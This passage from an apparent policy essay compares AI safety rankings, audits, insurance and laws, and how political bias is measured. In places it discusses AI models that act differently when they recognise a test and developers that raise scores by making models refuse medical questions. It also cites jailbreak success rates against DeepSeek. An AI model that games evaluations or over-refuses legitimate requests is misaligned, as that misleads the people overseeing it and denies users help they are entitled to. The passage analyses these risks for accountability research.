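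The two AI indexes differ in what they cover, how they measure it and how they weight it. The transparency index covers water use and the cost of building a model, which the AI Safety Index leaves out, and the AI Safety Index covers safety research and test results. Both include whistleblower protection, but the transparency index gives a point for disclosing a policy, while the AI Safety Index grade also depends on how good the policy is and how the company treats people who complain. That point is worth 1% of the transparency score, and each AI Safety Index reviewer decides how much whistleblower protection counts.

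Two indexes and seven companies are too few to show which source matters most here. Scope may well matter more than it did for the sustainability agencies, which were all trying to measure roughly the same thing. But if measurement matters as much as it did for them, publishing the weights would help readers less than one might hope. Weights decided the winner in the DecodingTrust example, but all the rankings there used the same scores.

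Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a rater effect, where an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. A similar effect could occur on the institute's panel, since its reviewers know which company they are grading and some grade several domains. Anthropic had the highest score in five of the six domains in July. It may be better than the others in most domains, but readers can't check for a rater effect while the individual grades are confidential.

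### First place doesn't mean safe

In November 2026, four months after Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories included Tegmark, whose institute had produced that ranking.

Tegmark's position is consistent, because a company can rank first without being safe if the others are doing worse. The institute never said that Anthropic was safe. It gave the company a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, and it had already criticised the weakened pause pledge, which the statement's organisers also cited. The statement would have baffled a newspaper reader who knew only that Anthropic had come first, but probably not one who had seen the grades.

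The institute asks reviewers to grade companies against fixed standards, not against each other. But it doesn't say which grade would make a company safe enough to rely on, and readers could mistake a C+ for a comfortable pass, as it is in most schools. Setting a pass mark before the reviewers see any evidence would make the result much harder to misread, because readers could see if even the top-ranked company had failed.

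An absolute verdict on a single company can also mislead people. A customer who read the statement and replaced Claude with a rival's model might feel safer, but the panel graded all eight other companies in the index lower than Anthropic.

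## How a score can have consequences for a developer

A low score has consequences for a developer only if somebody acts on it. Customers can leave, a large buyer can demand a certificate, an insurer can raise its premium, an auditor can publish a critical report, and a regulator can impose a fine. Any of these parties could serve as a forum in Bovens's sense, but none meets all of his requirements for accountability.

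| Channel | Who judges | What the developer must provide | What can follow | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Customers and journalists | Nothing | Lost sales, bad press | Any duty to answer |
| Purchasing | A corporate buyer | A certificate or outside assessment | A lost contract | An explanation to anyone except the buyer |
| Insurance | An insurer | Test results | A higher price or no cover | Attention to harms that nobody claims for |
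| Audit | An outside auditor | Internal records | A critical report | The power to punish |
| Law | A regulator or court | Published documents, incident reports | Fines | In the US, a rule on how safe is safe enough |

### Publicity

AI rankings are too new to show what years of publicity do to an industry, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere.

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Four weeks later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the results. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

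In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied the inspections and sales of 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county adopted the display rule at different times, so some restaurants had to show their card while others could choose whether to. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but much of the increase came from changes to the scoring rules, which added roughly 8.1 points in July 1997 and 2.3 in March 1998. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to compulsory cards. Comparing only the raw averages would make the cards look more than three times as effective.

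The cards also affected sales. Before 1998, a restaurant's sales didn't change with its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, sales rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. They rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

The most famous result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. This mattered because grades might have risen only because inspectors became more generous once a low grade could hurt a business, while a fall in illness suggested that kitchens were cleaner. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. The original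 method also produced nearly the same "effect" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stand by the decline relative to the rest of California. They concede that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could have happened if restaurant chains cleaned up all their branches, but it can't explain a fall that began four years before the cards were introduced. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results for scores and sales, so the cards probably changed both, but their benefit to health is doubtful.

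Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grading since the 2003 paper. Officials or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Conditions in Los Angeles were unusually good for restaurant grades to have an effect. Nearly every diner wants a clean kitchen, and diners could see the grade card in the window when they chose where to eat. All the cards used the same format. Inspectors made most visits at random times, and from July 1997 they deducted set points for each fault, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. AI rankings meet few of these conditions. A buyer may never see the ranking, publishers use different criteria, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, as a kitchen might if it knew when the inspector was coming.

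Compulsory display may matter too, though the Los Angeles evidence on this is weak. Scores rose by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 even where it was optional, but restaurants in the optional group may have expected display to become compulsory soon. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to take part, *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections resulted in a grade posted online. The Transparency Index has had a similar problem with developers that decline to submit reports.

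Grading schemes can also fail in practice. *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems in both how the schemes were designed and how they were run day to day. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

Leslie himself warned against copying the cards everywhere. His example, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), was a report card for health insurance plans. One customer wants the cheapest plan and another wants the best care at any price, so a single grade would mean different things to them. Insurers might also try to raise their grade even if it was based on the wrong criteria.

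Published death rates led some heart surgeons to turn patients away. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they could only use what was in the data, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than the data include.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of dying and 20 very ill ones with a 15% risk. The expected death rate is 4.6%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 very ill patients, it drops to 2%, although the surgeon's skill hasn't changed. Adjusting the death rate for patients' risk would remove all of this advantage only if the adjustment were perfect.

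*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national records of elderly heart patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. It covered heart attack patients as well as bypass patients, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack. Judging by their earlier hospital use, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those in other states, but heart attack patients didn't.

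Bypass operations increased, but only for healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

More of the sickest patients also went to teaching hospitals, which suggests that the report cards helped match difficult cases with better care. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They also mention anecdotal evidence that some hospitals later improved their care.

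An AI developer can improve its score by avoiding difficult cases. If an index penalised harmful medical advice, the developer could make its model decline medical questions. The loss would be small for people with a doctor but might be large for those without one. Tests for over-refusal partly address this, but they cover only the kinds of harmless request that the tester thought to include.

US law schools have appeared in a published ranking for decades, and most now plan around it. They break their rank down into its components and focus on the ones they can control. Many set targets for applicants' test scores and grades, and some have devised admission formulas to hit them. A school that does this may reject a promising applicant because of one poor test result.

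Some of this effort may improve a school, but the school prioritizes improvements according to the formula. A developer could treat the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators the same way and start with the easiest, such as returning the survey. That would be better than ignoring the index, but a higher grade earned this way would be weak evidence that the company's models had become safer.

### Purchasing and insurance

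A company that buys AI can demand evidence from the developer that the public can't. It can also refuse to sign a contract, so it doesn't have to rely on a low score to embarrass the developer.

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires companies that supply Microsoft with AI systems, including chatbots and large language models, to confirm each year that they follow its data protection requirements, which have a section on AI. Suppliers must also provide independent proof that they meet that section, either by paying for an outside assessment or by submitting a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

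Microsoft's suppliers have a status of green or red, and its purchasing software checks that a supplier's status is green before a new engagement can go ahead. If a supplier changes its profile and doesn't finish the new tasks within 90 days, its status turns red, and it may also lose its account in the payment system. Few AI rankings can have comparable consequences for a company.

According to Lippert, a director at Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind, an earlier version of the programme was stricter about sensitive uses, such as those with legal or psychological effects on people, and required ISO 42001 for them.

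ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, its risk assessments and who is responsible for what. It doesn't test whether a model gives dangerous answers. A company with excellent procedures could therefore hold the certificate and still sell a model that does badly on every safety benchmark, though good procedures ought to make that less likely. The standard already has some influence beyond Microsoft. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 36% of organisations said it influenced their responsible AI work, slightly more than the 33% that named NIST's framework.

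A buyer also has to know which differences between products matter. Otherwise, even an accurate composite index can serve mainly to sell the more expensive product. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes airport authorities choosing between two face recognition systems from the same vendor. Both had passed identical tests and were equally accurate. The vendor charged far more for one because it was faster, and justified the price with its own composite index, "system operational adequacy". But the extra speed was worth nothing to the airports, because passengers were standing in a queue anyway.

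Insurers have a more direct interest in how a system behaves, since they pay when it goes wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), planned to offer a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and liability insurance priced according to how safe the agent is.

Test results could affect the price of insurance. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The insurer's expected annual cost is $20,000, before overheads and profit. If testing shows that the chance is only 1%, the expected cost is $10,000, and a competitive insurer could charge much less. The developer can benefit from this difference even without press coverage.

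ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company to get insurance backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, based on documented failures such as made-up answers and prompt injection. The company's announcement doesn't include how many tests they failed, so outsiders can't tell by how much they qualified. In March 2026, the automation company UiPath also earned AIUC-1 certification. *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the standard covers more than 2,000 scenarios and that Schellman did the audit.

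A company that both writes the standard and arranges the insurance has an incentive to certify many customers. The usual reply is that an insurer that certifies bad agents will lose money on claims. This is a good reply if the company that sets the standard also bears the losses, but a weaker one if other insurers do. AIUC's use of an outside auditor also helps limit this conflict of interest.

Even a careful insurer only cares about harms that lead to claims. Customers may sue if an agent leaks their bank details, but people with strong accents may never find out that it gives them slightly worse service, and the insurer has no reason to check.

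### Audit

An auditor reports whether a company meets agreed criteria, not how it ranks against others, so every company can pass, or none. The auditor can also see things that a ranker usually can't, such as unpublished test results and records of who approved a release.

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the act as a possible move from disclosure to verification and compares its audits with those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

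The Act's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. A capable model trained more efficiently could fall below that compute threshold. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance.

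The audit is limited because each developer writes the safety framework it has to follow. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities every month and misses two months, while another promises to test once a year and does. An auditor would have to report a failure at the first company and could pass the second, although the first tested ten times as often. Developers that expect an audit may therefore write vaguer or weaker promises. The Act gives them some reason not to weaken an existing framework, since they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, but a company whose framework is weak from the start has no change to justify.

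The developer pays the auditor. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. That should stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year, which is a familiar weakness of company audits.

To be independent, an auditor should own no shares in the developer and should not have helped design the controls it is checking. Its fee should not depend on the result, and the developer should not be able to replace it quietly after a bad report. A public body could also assign the auditors and collect the fees. Independent auditors would be hard to find, because few people understand frontier AI well enough to audit it, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to.

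Publication partly makes up for this. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Other experts can then look for gaps, though they can't see what was redacted.

Audits vary in how much the auditor checks, and so in how sure the auditor can be. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, where they report that they saw nothing to suggest a problem, from reasonable assurance, where they have gathered enough evidence to say that the accounts are right. An AI audit could likewise range from a week of interviews to a year of access to the company's systems.

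AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI companies, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Levels like these would let readers tell a limited audit from a thorough one. They would also tempt people to rank companies by level, which would be a mistake because a thorough audit can find that a company is doing badly.

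### Law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Act all require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois Act as modelled largely on the other two. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, apart from the audits.

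The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and border control. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how the makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
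|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Main publications | Safety framework, transparency reports | Safety framework, transparency reports | The same, plus audit summary and redacted report | Summary of training data |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
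| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine in Europe would be $600 million. In Illinois, a repeat violation would cost up to $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue. According to Latham & Watkins, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, so people who are harmed can't use it to sue. The American fines look too small to deter a large developer by themselves. But a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could easily cost it more in lost contracts, so the law may work partly because buyers and insurers read about the finding.

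Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

None of these laws ranks developers or sets a benchmark score that a model must reach. The US laws let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable and then hold it to what it wrote. The EU's Code comes closest to using comparative scores. It lets a developer do less work on a new model if the developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, and benchmark results are part of that evidence.

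European law often states a goal in general terms and leaves the technical details to a standard. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify how robust. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to fill in the details. The finished standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it then has a "presumption of conformity", which means it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

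If there is a harmonised standard, a company that sells software for sorting job applications can follow it instead of working out for itself what "robust" means and persuading the authorities that it was right. An authority that disagrees then has to show why following the standard wasn't enough. Companies can still choose another method, but few are likely to give up this advantage, so whoever writes the standard has a lot of influence over what the law means in practice.

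An ISO 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption, because the standard isn't harmonised under the Act. Signing the Code of Practice doesn't create it either, although developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but no draft reached public consultation until October of that year, when one on quality management did. A separate standard is meant to cover trustworthiness, including robustness, transparency and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

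A finished standard will not determine when a system has changed enough to need a new assessment, which the Act requires after a "substantial modification." Ferrario gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, its developer retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The developer insists it is still the system that passed, but many doctors disagree. Rankings have the same problem whenever a developer updates a model and keeps its name.

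### Minimum thresholds or ranks

The best argument for thresholds is that a company can know in advance what it has to do, and a court can decide whether it did it. A rank also depends on what other developers do. A law that punished the lowest-ranked of nine developers would punish one every year even if all nine were safe, and only one if all nine were dangerous. A developer could also drop from fourth to sixth without changing anything, and it is hard to see what it would then have to answer for.

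The best argument for ranking companies is that a company has no reason to improve once it has passed a threshold. Los Angeles County had a minimum score for restaurants before it had grade cards. It could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, but inspectors could do little about one that scored 65. Only about a quarter of restaurants were clean enough for an A. Companies also lobby over where to set a threshold, and a compromise is likely to be low. Ranking doesn't require anyone to agree on how much safety is enough.

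But the Los Angeles cards graded each restaurant against set thresholds, not against other restaurants, so any number could earn an A. A restaurant was publicly rewarded for passing the higher thresholds and closed for failing the lowest. That combination got restaurants to improve their scores without any of them having to come last.

Bands have their own weakness because they concentrate the reward at the boundaries. With compulsory cards, an A was worth about 5% more in sales than a B, or roughly $13,000 a year for an average restaurant. A restaurant with 89 points could earn that by cleaning a dirty toilet, a two-point deduction, while one with 92 gained nothing by improving. AI developers would presumably also focus on the nearest boundary.

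Separate minimums for each criterion would be safer than a single threshold for an overall score. Ferrario describes combining a system's requirements into one "trustworthiness level" that auditors could follow over time, which would let them compare the system with its own past instead of with its rivals. But if the level is an average, it can hide a loss on one criterion, as a ranking can.

Thresholds seem better for requirements backed by legal penalties, while published scores are more useful for choosing between the companies that pass. Regulators can also use scores to see when a threshold has become too easy. If most developers pass by a wide margin, as they might within a year or two of any AI standard being introduced, the regulator can raise the threshold to a level that several of them already reach.

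## Disputed criteria and whose values a ranking spreads

When a developer can lose a contract over its score, it matters a lot who chose what the score measures. People can object that a criterion doesn't belong in the ranking, that the ranker has defined it wrongly, or that it carries too much or too little weight. A publisher that confuses these objections will offer the wrong remedy, such as letting readers change the weights when they object to a definition.

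### Whether military work belongs on the list

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index flagged this as an emerging harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, they criticised Anthropic in particular for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

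Krishan writes that the strike killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but argued that even using it in the strike wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Those red lines forbid fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but allow AI to help choose targets. In February the company had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract.

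The argument for counting military work is that a company can follow all its own rules while its product contributes to people's deaths. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the index, made roughly this point to Krishan, saying that the rules cover kinds of use rather than results. By this argument, an index of harm should count results such as the bombing of a school.

The main objection to penalising developers for military ties is that many people consider it legitimate, or even a duty, to help their own country's armed forces. Someone with that view might mark Anthropic down for refusing the Pentagon. The evidence is also poor, since armies keep secrets and even the supplier's chief executive may not know what happened. Alibaba and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties, and a grader has no good way to check. The criterion could therefore penalise whichever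 companies journalists investigate.

A ranker could narrow the dispute by grading a company's safeguards instead of its choice of customers. A pacifist and a general might both want a supplier to know what its system is doing and to investigate when something goes wrong. The institute takes a similar approach in advising Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards for military use.

### How much extinction should count

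Existential safety makes up a sixth of a company's grade in the same index. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all signed a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, so those companies have little basis for objecting to being graded on it. How much it should count toward the grade is harder to settle.

How much existential safety should count towards a grade depends on how likely and how near extinction seems. A reader who thinks it a remote possibility will see a sixth of the grade as speculation, while one who expects it within a decade might find a sixth far too low. Mistral's leaders consistently play down such risks, so its F for existential safety partly reflects a disagreement about the future.

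Anthropic's grade depends on how much weight existential safety gets. The company would get a B- if existential safety were left out, and gets a C+ with it counting for a sixth of the score. If existential safety counted for half, the company would score between 2.1 and 2.3, which is a C. All three grades are calculated correctly, and more evidence about Anthropic wouldn't show which one is right.

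### What counts as politically neutral

Most people probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't push its users towards a political party. But governments and companies have published very different rules for how chatbots should handle politics.

The US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means not slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which was a failure of accuracy. But its definition of DEI also includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names no dogma from the other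 side of politics.

The order is easier to satisfy than its title suggests. A developer may build in a political judgement if the user asked for it or can readily find out about it, and can show this by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. The procurement guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, help for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, though the guidance sets no pass mark. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract. The guidance restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes it sound more even-handed, but the order remains in force. The Department of Energy (2026)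 has since issued guidance on putting the principles into its own contracts.

China's national standard for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, governs the same kinds of answer but doesn't require neutrality. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (CSET, 2026), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Another nine are forms of discrimination. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

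A model that refuses everything would also fail the Chinese standard. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse, and the second set has to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft required models to refuse more than 95% of the questions in the first set. The standard is officially a recommendation, but developers have to show compliance when they apply for a licence, and the authorities also run their own tests.

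The China Media Project (2025) argues that the standard puts the regime's political security first. The standard's required keyword list supports this, since it needs at least 200 words for each risk to socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but doesn't need any for the other risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests for political bias a few weeks apart. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 is used to grade the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about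 30% lower. The models showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides. Its main measure is even-handedness, which is whether a model helps both sides equally well, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

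Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 without one. Anthropic warns that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so this difference could explain some of Claude's five-point lead over GPT-5. Llama 4 was run with its system prompt and still came last by a wide margin.

| Rule or test | What passes | Who judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
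| US order | Accurate answers, with no slant that the user didn't ask for and can't find out about | The agency buying the model | None |
| Chinese standard | Answers free of 31 risks, and refusals of the right questions | The developer and the authorities | 90% of answers |
| OpenAI | Answers without five kinds of bias | GPT-5 | None |
| Anthropic | Equally good help for opposite sides | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None |

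Suppose someone asks a model to write a persuasive essay arguing that Taiwan should declare independence. The model could write an accurate but one-sided essay, or it could refuse.

| Rule or test | One-sided essay | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| US order | Probably passes, because the user asked for the slant | Unclear |
| Chinese standard | Almost certainly fails, as separatism | Passes |
| OpenAI | Passes if it doesn't inflame the issue or pose as the model's own opinion | Loses points |
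| Anthropic | Depends on the matching essay against independence | Loses points |

Whether the essay passes Anthropic's test could depend on a second essay that the user never sees. If the model argued just as well against independence, it would count as even-handed, but it would still get no credit on a separate measure of how often answers acknowledge opposing views. The US order doesn't specify whether refusing is neutral, though one of its complaints is about a model that celebrated other groups' achievements but refused to celebrate white people's. An agency might therefore object if the model wrote one essay and refused the other.

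The example goes beyond the two companies' tests, which mostly cover American politics. OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but people in Taipei, Beijing and Washington may still disagree about which answer is biased.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government has also scored models on their politics. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

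The test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1 was therefore about twice as likely as the American models to do this in English, and at least four times as likely in Chinese. The headline would exaggerate the problem for an American company that uses only English.

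Two months later, CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. On the same questions, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese and higher in English. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier DeepSeek report because the question set changed.

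In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. He makes uncensored AI models and campaigns for open ones, so he has an interest in the dispute too. He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can check, left out other open models such as Llama, and never tested American models for American bias. He also argues that a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese censorship will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that this isn't a security flaw.

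The complaint about open models is only partly fair, since one of the OpenAI models in the comparison, gpt-oss, has open weights. A better objection is that CAISI did not test for American bias. It could have written another 190 questions about American history and foreign policy and checked how often every model repeated the US government's misleading claims. Without such a test, the evaluation can show that DeepSeek's models lean towards the Chinese government's views, but not that the American models are more neutral overall.

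A false statement about a massacre is false whoever checks it, so CAISI's count of inaccurate claims can be defended on plain matters of fact. It is harder to defend when CAISI calls a claim misleading, because someone has to decide which context an honest answer needs. CAISI, which made that decision, is an agency under a commerce secretary who announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". A reader can doubt the political findings and still accept the security findings, which don't have this problem. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

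DeepSeek can't easily satisfy both governments. It helped draft the Chinese standard, which may prohibit answers about Taiwan or Tibet that CAISI would consider accurate. A low score from CAISI on these questions may therefore show that a company obeys Chinese law rather than that it is careless. That is still useful for an American buyer to know.

### Who judges the harm

Ordinary people also disagree about which answers are harmful, but most benchmarks record only one verdict for each answer, which hides the disagreement. If 60 out of 100 raters call an answer safe, its recorded verdict may just be "safe".

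The *DICES Dataset* (2023) keeps the individual ratings. Large and varied groups of people answered a series of safety questions about each of 1,340 conversations with chatbots, producing more than 2.5 million ratings. The dataset's makers modelled how ratings varied with people's backgrounds, but they caution that some disagreement is noise from careless raters or badly designed questions. They call the dataset a first step towards understanding how raters' backgrounds affect their views of safety.

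*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,500 people from 75 countries, who first described their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with language models, many on controversial subjects, and scored the answers. The data link every score to a profile of the person who gave it, so someone ranking models can check whether a model that one group scores highly also scores highly with another.

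Even this sample is far from global. All the participants spoke English and worked for an online recruitment platform. Two groups of about 300 people each were designed to match the British and American populations, which leaves roughly a dozen people for each of the other countries. A ranker couldn't responsibly infer what Kenyans or Peruvians consider harmful from a dozen English speakers.

The mix of raters can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose people in group 1 judge 10% of model A's answers harmful and 20% of model B's, while people in group 2 judge 25% of A's harmful and 15% of B's. The table shows the average harm rate for three panels.

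| Panel | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% group 1, 20% group 2 | 13% | 19% |
| Half from each group | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 20% group 1, 80% group 2 | 22% | 16% |

Whoever recruits the panel sets a weight, just as someone who decides that privacy counts for 60% does, but readers are much less likely to notice the recruiter's choice.

One response is to replace the single standard with models fitted to individual users. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data to study models fine-tuned in this way. If everyone had a model adjusted to their own idea of harm, a general ranking would be little use on disputed subjects. Personalization may suit matters of taste, but it doesn't help when one person's preferred answer harms someone else.

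### How one group's values could become hard to change

Some critics fear that shared criteria will gradually shut out alternatives. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone turns a criterion into a test.
2. Developers train models to do well on the test.
3. Those models score other models and produce data for training them.
4. People judge later criteria by how well they agree with the models and tests that already exist.

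OpenAI certainly took the first step, which it describes as translating "principles into a measurable signal", and the five faults are the result. This step excludes anything that doesn't fit the test, such as political slant in the web pages a model chooses to read, which OpenAI left for separate work.

There is also good evidence for the second step, training models to meet the criteria. OpenAI says it built its test to "test and train" its models. The Chinese standard suggests using the bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for matching written traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to tell from its answers whether it is conservative or liberal.

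It is less clear whose criterion came first. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and a company that sells to the government has an obvious reason to care about that campaign. But Anthropic had trained models on such traits since early 2024 and had reported on political bias since February 2025, five months before the executive order, so the order may have encouraged the work but can't have started it.

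The scoring part of the third step is also well documented, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged these tests. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the choice of judge matters. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but vague and didn't really do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. The judges differed most on Llama 4, which came last and would have looked better with a different judge.

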